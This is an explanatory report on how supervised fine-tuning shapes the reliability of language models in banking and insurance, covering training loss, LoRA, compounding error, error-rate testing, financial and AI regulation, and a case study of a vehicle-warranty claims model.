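# Reliability of supervised fine-tuned language models in high-stakes regulated use

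## How supervised fine-tuning works and how reliability is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pre-trained language model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Banks and insurers use it to fit general-purpose models to their own products and rules, using answers their staff have approved. The argument for using SFT in regulated work is that a model trained on approved answers will stay close to them, so a firm can trust it where a wrong answer costs money or breaks the law. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinGuard* that a single non-compliant exchange can expose a financial institution to regulatory penalties and directly harm its customers. Whether the argument holds depends largely on what "close" means, and SFT trains for a narrower kind of closeness than the argument requires.

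### From next-word prediction to approved answers

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The software can sample tokens according to their probabilities, or it can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during pre-training. Pre-training runs the model on huge quantities of text and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token.

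Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained to predict web text, which is a different task from answering a customer. To build InstructGPT, they hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of the desired answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts. In two further stages, contractors ranked the model's outputs and reinforcement learning trained the model to favour the kind they preferred. Human judges preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Because this result reflects the whole procedure, it is weak evidence about SFT alone.

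In the SFT stage, each training example consists of a prompt x and an approved answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T. The training software feeds in both and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model assigns to the approved token given the prompt and all the earlier approved tokens. It then adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

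This sum is the loss. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models via On-Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same formula averaged over a dataset, and Dou and colleagues use it to train a model that spots violations of financial rules. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69 and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The software then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. This step raises the score of the approved token at each position and lowers the scores of the other tokens, with the largest changes where the approved token was improbable. Repeating the process thousands of times makes the approved answers likely.

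Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so many firms use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix θ₀ with k rows and d columns, *BaLoRA* (2026) writes the output of a layer as

y = θ₀x + θ_B θ_A x

The matrix θ_A reduces the input x to r numbers, with r far smaller than k or d, and θ_B expands them back to full size. θ_B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. After training, engineers can add the product θ_B θ_A to θ₀, and the finished model then takes no more computation to run than the base model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported that the method trained up to 10,000 times fewer weights on GPT-3 and used a third of the memory. QLoRA applies the same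 method to a compressed model.

Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, makes sense for small datasets. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to represent what a model learns from a megabit or gigabit of training data. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation if configured correctly. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. A bank that switches methods therefore has a new model to test, even if its benchmark score is unchanged.

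### What a low loss guarantees

Suppose a bank has approved this reply about a loan: "If you repay this loan before its term ends, the bank will not charge you a fee." The reply has 20 tokens if each word, each punctuation mark and the end marker counts as one. If the fine-tuned model assigns probability 0.98 to each token in turn, sampling reproduces the reply with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 0.999 per token, the probability rises to 98%. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, so it is 0.40 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

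Greedy decoding reproduces the sentence every time in both cases, because each approved token is the most likely one at its position. It would do so even if each approved token had a probability of only 0.4, as long as every other token's probability was lower. But if another token has a probability of 0.51 at one position and the approved token has 0.49, greedy decoding gets that position wrong every time, whereas sampling would pick the approved token about half the time.

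Longer answers are harder to reproduce word for word. The replies in the test set that Dou and colleagues built average 1,723 tokens, and a model that gave each approved token a probability of 0.999 would reproduce a reply of that length only 18% of the time. Exact reproduction is unnecessary because a long reply has many acceptable wordings, but the loss doesn't measure acceptability. It depends only on the probability of the one approved token at each position, however the remaining probability is distributed among other tokens.

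In the loan reply, the model gives the word "not" a probability of 0.98. The other 2% could go to "never", which would be harmless, or to "charge", which would produce "the bank will charge you a fee". The loss at that position is 0.0202 in either case, the same as for "ends" when the alternative is "finishes". But if the 2% goes to "charge", then 2% of the sampled replies that reach "will" state the opposite of the bank's policy in fluent English. A developer could give such words extra weight during training, but the standard loss treats a dropped "not" like any other missed token.

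Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a wider argument on the difference between tokens. Their target is a popular calculation: if each token has a 1% chance of error, a 100-token answer is correct only 37% of the time, and long answers are hopeless. They object that most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and from what is already on the page. In the studies they review, only some 5% to 10% of tokens carry the real risk, among them factual claims and logical operators. They propose

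P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where n is the number of tokens, k the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non the two error rates. With two key tokens at a 2% error rate and 18 others at 0.01%, the loan reply comes out right 96% of the time, well above 67%. The paper is a synthesis, mostly by independent researchers, and they concede that nobody has yet measured all these quantities together on one benchmark. The formula is a way of thinking more than a result. Still, it cuts both ways for a compliance department. Long answers are less fragile than the popular calculation implies, and an average error rate per token is a poor guide when the harm sits in a handful of words.

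The training loss is an average over the training pairs, so a low loss is evidence about those pairs. If a customer asks about repaying a joint loan after a bereavement, and no training prompt resembles the question, the training loss puts no limit on how wrong the reply can be. The model will still reply, quite possibly in the tone it was trained to use.

### Imitation and compounding error

SFT is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies the recorded decisions of an expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token training as a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains the learner to predict each recorded decision. Roboticists have known for decades that this method gives the learner no examples of recovering from mistakes the expert never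 makes. For instance, a car trained on the decisions of careful drivers gets no examples of steering back from the verge, because careful drivers never end up there.

The same gap exists in text. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the approved tokens before it, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) defines this mismatch as exposure bias, in which, once the output departs from the reference answer, later predictions depend on contexts that training may not have covered. SFT also doesn't train the model to recover from such a departure. If the loan reply reaches "the bank will charge", no approved answer continues from there, and the most natural continuation may be a fee with an invented percentage.

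Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a worst-case bound for this. Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's chance of a mistake at a step in a situation the expert would have met. If a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. T is squared because the first mistake can occur at any of T steps, each with probability of roughly ε, and can spoil up to T steps. For ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.4 for a 20-step answer and 40 for a 200-step answer.

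This is a worst case, but one that real problems can reach. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

An error rate of 1% over 100 steps can lead to about 29 mistakes if errors carry over, compared with one if they don't. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst case for a student language model that learns from a teacher model's text.

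Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also propose a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert marks the right decision for each situation the learner reached, and the next round of training includes those corrections. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the expected total error grows in proportion to T instead of T². In a bank, the equivalent would be compliance staff correcting the model's drafts from the point where they go wrong, which is slower and more expensive than writing example answers once.

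Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that quadratic growth is inherent in copying. The older analysis bounds the error at a typical step and then multiplies by the length. SFT, however, minimises a sum of logarithms, and that sum is the logarithm of the probability of the entire answer, so the training fits whole answers. Their proof follows one event: does the learner depart from the expert anywhere in the sequence? Up to the first departure the two texts are identical. It therefore makes no difference whether one computes the chance of departure along the expert's text or along the learner's, and the shift to unfamiliar contexts drops out of the calculation. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they show, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

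shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest total score an answer can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate models that training searches. The length of the reply, T, does not appear in the bound. If the bank scores each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, R is 1 for a reply of any length. If each step is scored separately, R grows with T, and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than to its square. In the loan example with 0.98 per token, the chance of any departure is 33%, so at most 33% of replies are spoiled, whatever follows the first wrong word.

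Some of the theorem's conditions fit office work poorly. It assumes a deterministic expert, whereas two compliance officers will word the same refusal differently. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. In the worst case, when penalties accumulate step by step, the number of examples required grows with the square of the length. The theorem also assumes that the class of models contains one that behaves exactly like the expert. The researchers guaranteed this in their experiments by giving the learner the same architecture as the expert. The shortfall did not grow with length on a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did on a toy language task that involved closing brackets in the correct order. They attributed this to longer bracket strings requiring a more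 complex model.

Rohatgi and colleagues study the case where no model in the class matches the expert. They prove that even when some available model is within a small distance of the expert, the model that next-token training selects can be off by that distance multiplied by the length of the sequence, up to a ceiling. In the worst case, every objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem. A known statistical method avoids it but is too demanding to run in practice. In robotics, one cause of such mismatch is an expert who acts on information that the learner cannot observe. A similar mismatch can arise at regulated firms, where the adviser who wrote the approved answer probably had the customer's file open. If the prompt leaves the file out, more examples of the same kind will not fix the mismatch.

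So compounding error is avoidable under certain conditions, but a firm would struggle to tell from its training loss whether those conditions hold, so it has to look at what the model does.

### Four measures of reliability

Firms rarely rely on SFT alone. Continued pre-training trains the model further to predict the next word in text from one field, such as company filings or policy documents, before it is trained on example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores answers the model generates and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, often with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Retrieval adds passages from a document store to the question so that the answer can draw on current text. A checker model, such as FinGuard, checks whether a request or an answer breaks a rule or lacks support. Any of these can improve one aspect of reliability and leave another unchanged,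 which is a good reason to measure four aspects separately.

Format compliance is the share of outputs that follow the required structure exactly, whether or not their content is right. If the bank's software expects a record with a loan number, a yes or no for the fee and an amount, a short program can check the format of every output, but a record with the wrong amount will still pass. Format is the easiest thing for SFT to teach because the same structural tokens recur across the training examples. When Dou and colleagues scored FinGuard's outputs during RL, they distinguished format errors from content errors by giving 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong label and −0.5 for a malformed output.

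Accuracy is the share of outputs whose content agrees with the facts or with a reference answer. Specialists can disagree about the reference answer. The three financial experts who labelled the FinGuard test set initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and removed 30 of the 1,050 items because they could not agree on them. A model that scores 95% on such a set matches the labels the experts settled on for 95% of the remaining items, and the score excludes the hardest ones.

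Restraint is measured on prompts that lack essential facts. It is the share of these prompts on which the model asks for the facts, says they are missing or declines to answer, instead of filling the gap itself. Testers have to write such prompts deliberately, because the questions in an ordinary test set have answers. They also have to report how often the model declines questions it could have answered, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. In a related measurement, Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%, on tasks where the output should contain only information from the input.

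Repeatability is the share of repeated runs on the same input that give the same output. A highly repeatable model can still be wrong, though repeatability is easy to mistake for accuracy. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish reasoning slips, which vary from one sample to the next, from knowledge gaps, which produce the same error in every sample. Taking the majority answer over several runs can correct reasoning slips but not knowledge gaps.

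### How much testing proves how much

A model with a 1% error rate gives 1,000 wrong replies in every 100,000. Even small error rates therefore matter in regulated work, and establishing them takes a lot of testing.

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials. It takes 300 clean trials to bound the failure rate at 1%, and 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%. After 1,000 clean trials, a firm still cannot rule out 300 wrong replies in its next 100,000. Small validation sets therefore give only loose bounds. Dou and colleagues checked their automatic labelling against 50 human-labelled examples and reported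 an F1 score (a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms) above 0.95. Even if all 50 labels had been correct, the upper bound on the labelling error rate would have been 6%.

The usual textbook confidence interval for a failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval is unreliable when the observed rate is near zero. With 2 failures in 200 trials, the observed rate is 1% and the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which would imply certainty that the true rate is zero.

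The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids both problems. It goes through the possible true rates p and keeps each one that would make the observed rate p̂ unsurprising, with the standard error computed from p itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Solving for p gives the two ends:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

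For 2 failures in 200 replies, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, or roughly 300 to 3,600 wrong replies in every 100,000. If a test of n replies finds no failures, the upper end of the interval is roughly 3.8/n. This is a little higher than the limit from the 3/n rule because the Wilson interval splits its 5% risk of error between the two ends, while the 3/n rule puts it all on the upper end.

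Both calculations assume independent trials drawn from the mix of prompts the model will receive in use. Running 20 prompts 50 times each gives 1,000 outputs and plenty of evidence about repeatability, but it tests accuracy on only 20 prompts. The choice of prompts matters even more. Developers commonly test on examples held back from the training set, which have the same omissions as the rest of it. If nobody at the bank wrote a prompt about a joint loan after a bereavement, the held-back prompts won't include one, and no number of error-free trials on them can put a limit on the model's error rate for that question.

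## What financial rules require of a generative model

Financial regulators don't specify an acceptable error rate, so a bank that has put an upper bound on its model's error rate still has to determine whether that bound is low enough. Regulators also use "approved" differently from the people who write training data. Staff who prepare examples for SFT approve example answers in advance, while the rules either require a qualified person to approve a particular communication or hold a licensed firm responsible for it. A reply that a model writes for one customer has usually had no such approval, even if it closely resembles the training examples.

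### Approving what customers read

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for brokers in the United States. Its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal (a qualified supervisor at the firm) to approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA. A written communication counts as retail if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. One that reaches 25 or fewer is correspondence, which a firm can supervise under its own procedures without a principal's advance approval. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) lists further exceptions, including messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. All these communications must be fair and balanced, with no false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

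A newly written answer to one investor looks like correspondence, which no principal has to approve first. FINRA is more cautious about chatbots in general, saying that their messages may fall into any category, depending on their nature. Suppose a broker fine-tunes a model so thoroughly that 26 investors who ask about a fund in the same month receive the same promotional paragraph. That paragraph has reached more than 25 people, so a careful lawyer could conclude that a principal should have approved it. FINRA does not discuss this case. If the lawyer is right, a model that repeats itself faces a stricter rule than one that rewords every answer, even though repeated text is much easier to check.

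A principal's approval also does not guarantee compliance. Firms must obtain it before they file a communication with FINRA's advertising reviewers. In filings from 2023–2025, the reviewers still found that 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use and 24% of the 4,501 filed before use were non-compliant. The rate was about 69% for filings by firms in their first year of membership. These are not random samples, because the filing rules single out new firms and certain products, and the percentages don't distinguish a missing disclosure from a false claim. Still, comparisons of a fine-tuned model with human-approved text should not assume that the human error rate is close to zero.

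In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the blanket requirement, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Each firm would decide in written procedures which categories of retail communication need approval before use. It would consider factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message makes a recommendation and whether it addresses a particular person. A firm that let some messages out unreviewed would have to train its staff, monitor compliance and keep evidence that it had done so. Comments closed on 11 September 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve any change to the rule.

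In the United Kingdom, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits anyone acting in the course of business from communicating an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, unless that person is authorised or an authorised person has approved the content. An authorised bank can therefore issue its own promotions, including through a chatbot, without separate approval under section 21. The bank must still meet the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) standard that promotions be fair, clear and not misleading. The reply about early repayment may not be a promotion, since it answers an existing borrower and does not invite anyone to buy anything.

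A technology company without authorisation is in a harder position, because it needs an authorised firm to approve the content of its promotions, and no firm can check a reply that does not yet exist. The company could restrict the model to choosing among texts the firm has already approved, but then the model would no longer write the answers. The FCA's conduct rules for investment business also bar firms from approving a promotion that will take place in an "interactive dialogue", which seems to cover a chatbot conversation. This is arguable, though, because the secondary legislation treats a lasting record of the exchange as a sign that a communication is not of this kind, and chat systems usually keep one.

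### Model risk guidance

Rules for banks' models existed long before banks used chatbots, and applied mainly to software that estimates credit losses or flags suspicious payments. In the United States the central text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. It called on banks to validate each model by examining its design and the evidence for that design, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. The people validating a model were to be independent of those who built it. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, keep an inventory of their models, and write documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and its limits.

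The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, so a supplier that still advertises compliance with SR 11-7 is citing a withdrawn document. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation, which should generally be completed before first use, as well as monitoring, documentation and checks on models bought from suppliers. The timing and frequency of validation now depend on the model and the bank. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, but supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

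The most important part for language models is a footnote that excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A statistical model that scores a borrower is therefore in scope, while a language model that writes the letter about the score is not. Banks must still decide how to govern anything the guidance excludes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the exclusion and adds that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

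On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework for bank examiners. The title is the federal government's current name for artificial intelligence. The framework suggests that examiners judge a system more by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and agent-initiated messages to customers in the second.

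The loan reply closely fits this framework. Legal 500 reports that the OCC specifically mentions hallucinations about fees, rates, account status and policies. The OCC suggests that banks limit what a system can tell customers automatically, verify higher-stakes answers and correct mistakes promptly. After an error, a bank may also need to identify every affected customer, assess the harm to each and verify independently that it has remedied that harm. This is much more work than correcting one reply, and the bank cannot do it unless it has kept the replies.

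Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes a purpose statement in which a bank can specify, in testable terms, when a system may act alone and when it should abstain or refer the matter to a person. Activity outside that purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, a bank could require that staff handle every question about a joint loan after a bereavement, and then score any answer from the model as a failure, even one that an ordinary accuracy test would mark correct.

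None of this binds a bank directly. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC mostly writes about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework matters in practice because of the questions examiners are likely to ask under laws that already bind the bank.

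The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 defines "model" more broadly than the April 2026 US guidance. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own internal models. It covers quantitative methods that process data into output, including qualitative output. A language model that writes text can therefore count as a model under SS1/23, whereas the US guidance excludes it. A bank within scope should record such a model in its inventory, classify its risk, have independent staff validate it, and monitor its performance. SS1/23 sets no accuracy threshold, so the bank chooses measures that suit the use.

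Conduct regulators have so far preferred to apply their existing rules to AI. In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan to introduce extra rules for AI. It relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on the regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas of the business. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral. It accepts generative tools as part of a firm's system for supervising communications if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. It also lists hallucination among the accuracy problems that a firm's risk management might address.

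### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, two of which concern finance directly. The first is evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores, except in systems that detect financial fraud. The second is risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor insurance claims, lending to companies, and chatbots that answer questions about loan fees fall outside both entries. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile individuals, as most credit scoring systems do.

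These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, so papers that still give August 2026 are out of date. A bank that assesses borrowers with AI at the end of 2026 does not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 15.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The Act leaves the choice of metric open, so the provider of a language model could report how often the model's credit grade matches an expert panel's and leave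 out how often its written explanation contains an invented income figure. Both are measures of accuracy in the ordinary sense, but a model can do well on the first and badly on the second.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is difficult when the text is fluent. A loan officer who has read 99 sound assessments has little reason to read the hundredth closely, even though it may contain the wrong income. Steptoe draws a similar lesson from the OCC's framework, that designating a reviewer may not amount to meaningful oversight if that person lacks the information, authority or practical ability to intervene.

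### Error rates and repeated runs

None of these texts sets a maximum error rate for a generative model. The April 2026 guidance, which excludes generative models, refers to performance thresholds that the bank has established. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each risk tier. Article 15 requires the provider to declare a figure but does not specify what it should be.

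The firm has to choose an error limit and defend it with enough error-free trials, about 3,000 for a limit of one wrong fee answer in 1,000. Even then, a single average may not satisfy an examiner. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the monitoring component as covering both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Omitting "not" from the loan reply is an example of such an event.

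None of these rules requires identical outputs on repeated runs. Article 15 comes closest with its duty to "perform consistently", but that duty concerns the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the system's life. A model can meet it while wording the same correct answer in five ways, but one that approves a borrower on one run and rejects the same borrower on the next would have trouble, because at least one of those decisions is presumably wrong. The OCC assumes some variation. Morrison Foerster report that monitoring thresholds may reflect a use case's "expected variability", and Steptoe report that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for systems with nondeterministic outputs.

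Regulators ask for records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions among the OCC's considerations. American regulators had already asked banks in October 2026 whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

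To reconstruct an exchange without rerunning the model, a bank needs to store the customer's question, any retrieved passages, the model version and the reply. If it keeps only the question and plans to rerun the model when a complaint arrives, it may get a different reply. But even a complete log proves only what the model wrote. A lender in the United States that turns down an applicant must be able to give the reasons in an adverse action notice. One factor in the OCC's tiering method is therefore whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that meets such obligations. An explanation that the model generates afterwards may be plausible but unrelated to how it reached the decision.

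### Who answers for a mistake

A firm that uses a model is generally answerable to customers and regulators for the model's mistakes. FINRA holds its members responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system wrote them. The OCC holds that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and Legal 500 notes that a false statement about a fee may expose the bank to claims under the US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices. In the United Kingdom, a private customer who loses money because a firm broke the FCA's rules on promotions can sue the firm for damages. A firm cannot defend itself against a customer who received a wrong answer by showing that the model reproduced its approved training answers accurately in every other case.

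A contract may require the supplier to compensate the bank, but it cannot transfer the bank's regulatory duties. Customers will seldom have a simple way to claim compensation from the supplier. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states had to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unexpected repayment fee.

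Under the AI Act, a bank's duties also depend on whether it is a deployer, which uses a system, or a provider, which develops one and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties, including technical documentation, a conformity assessment before use and the accuracy declaration. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is a provider even if it never sells the system. Article 25 also makes a bank the provider if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

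The legal consequences of fine-tuning can therefore depend on its purpose. A bank that trains a general-purpose chat model to assess loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If it trains the same model to answer questions about fees, it may still be the provider of the resulting chatbot, but Articles 14 and 15 do not apply because the use is not high-risk. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring system and fine-tunes it on its own customers' data becomes the provider if the supplier's original assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

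The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission indicated that a company that modifies such a model takes on these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/70,000 of that threshold. Very few banks will exceed the threshold by training on approved answers. But a bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it hasn't modified the model.

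## An insurer's claims model: perfect format, imperfect content

Vehicle warranty claims are not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so a firm that automates part of the process largely sets its own accuracy standard. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), Mo, Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to read a claim and propose the repair. In their main test, every output had the required format and 81.5% had acceptable content. The data came from PCMI, which employs one of the four researchers and sells software to insurers, car makers and claims administrators.

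### Training on past claims

Each claim contains three short texts by a repair technician: the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the correction, which is the repair the shop recorded. The model receives the complaint and the cause and must produce the correction as a single line that begins "Corrective actions included:" and then names the action, for example "repaired right front wheel".

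Technicians write these texts in a hurry. They use shorthand such as "r&r", misspell parts, copy passages between records and mix in billing notes. The researchers' cleaning program deleted copied passages, expanded abbreviations with a custom dictionary, corrected common misspellings, removed administrative text and dropped claims that were incomplete or badly garbled. About 2.0 million claims remained.

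The base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model. Mo and colleagues applied LoRA with r = 32 to all the attention and feed-forward matrices, training about 84 million parameters, or 1% of the model. They made one pass through the training data and computed the SFT loss only on the correction.

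Human annotators then scored each proposed repair against the recorded one on a six-point scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1.0 means the proposal covers every recorded action and adds nothing wrong. A score of 0.8 allows minor omissions but no major errors, and 0.6 means important parts are missing. The study counts 0.8 or more as correct, so the abstract's description of about 80% of cases as "near-identical matches" is generous.

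### Results on 200 claims

The main test used 200 human-verified claims. It compared the fine-tuned model with its base model, tested with and without a prompt specifying the format, and with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. An output counted as usable if it contained an identifiable repair, even in the wrong format. The last column, calculated from the others, treats unusable outputs as failures.

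| Model | Correct format | Usable | Accuracy on usable outputs | Correct out of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no format prompt | 0% | 8.0% | 56.0% | about 4.5% |
| DeepSeek, format prompt | 6.5% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 19.0% |
| Qwen, format prompt | 86.5% | 97.5% | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

The 56.0% in the first row comes from only 16 usable outputs, and its 95% interval runs from about 33% to 77%, so it is little evidence of how that model compares with the other two untuned ones. The fine-tuned model's lead over Qwen is much better supported. Over all 200 claims, the intervals are 75.5% to 86.3% for the fine-tuned model and 53.6% to 67.0% for Qwen.

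The format scores exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the DeepSeek base model was a poor choice for a one-line answer. It had learned to write out its reasoning first, and the sample outputs in the study break off mid-sentence, before that reasoning is complete. The format prompt told it not to reason but included no sample claims with their answers. Such examples might have helped both prompted models.

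The perfect format score also has a margin of error. With no failures in 200 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 malformed outputs per 100,000. Mo and colleagues write that fine-tuning "effectively restricted" the output to the required format, but SFT only makes malformed outputs improbable, and ruling them out requires a different method.

### How constrained decoding guarantees a format

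Constrained decoding enforces a structure while the model is writing. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each may hold. Software converts the schema into rules about what can come next. At every step, it finds the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

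p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A), for each token v in A

Suppose the bank's loan record has a field for whether early repayment incurs a fee, and the field must contain "yes" or "no". The correct answer is "no". The model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "yes", 0.10 to "no", and 0.60 to a token that would begin "It depends on the loan". Constrained decoding removes this hedge, which was the model's most likely response, leaving "yes" at 0.75 and "no" at 0.25. The record will now always have a valid format, but greedy decoding will always fill in the wrong answer.

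Software can enforce the format because the rules depend only on the schema and the text so far. Whether "yes" is correct depends on the loan agreement, which is not in the schema. A schema can narrow the options, for instance to a list of approved repairs, but the model still has to choose among them. The bank would not need the model if the rules alone determined the right answer.

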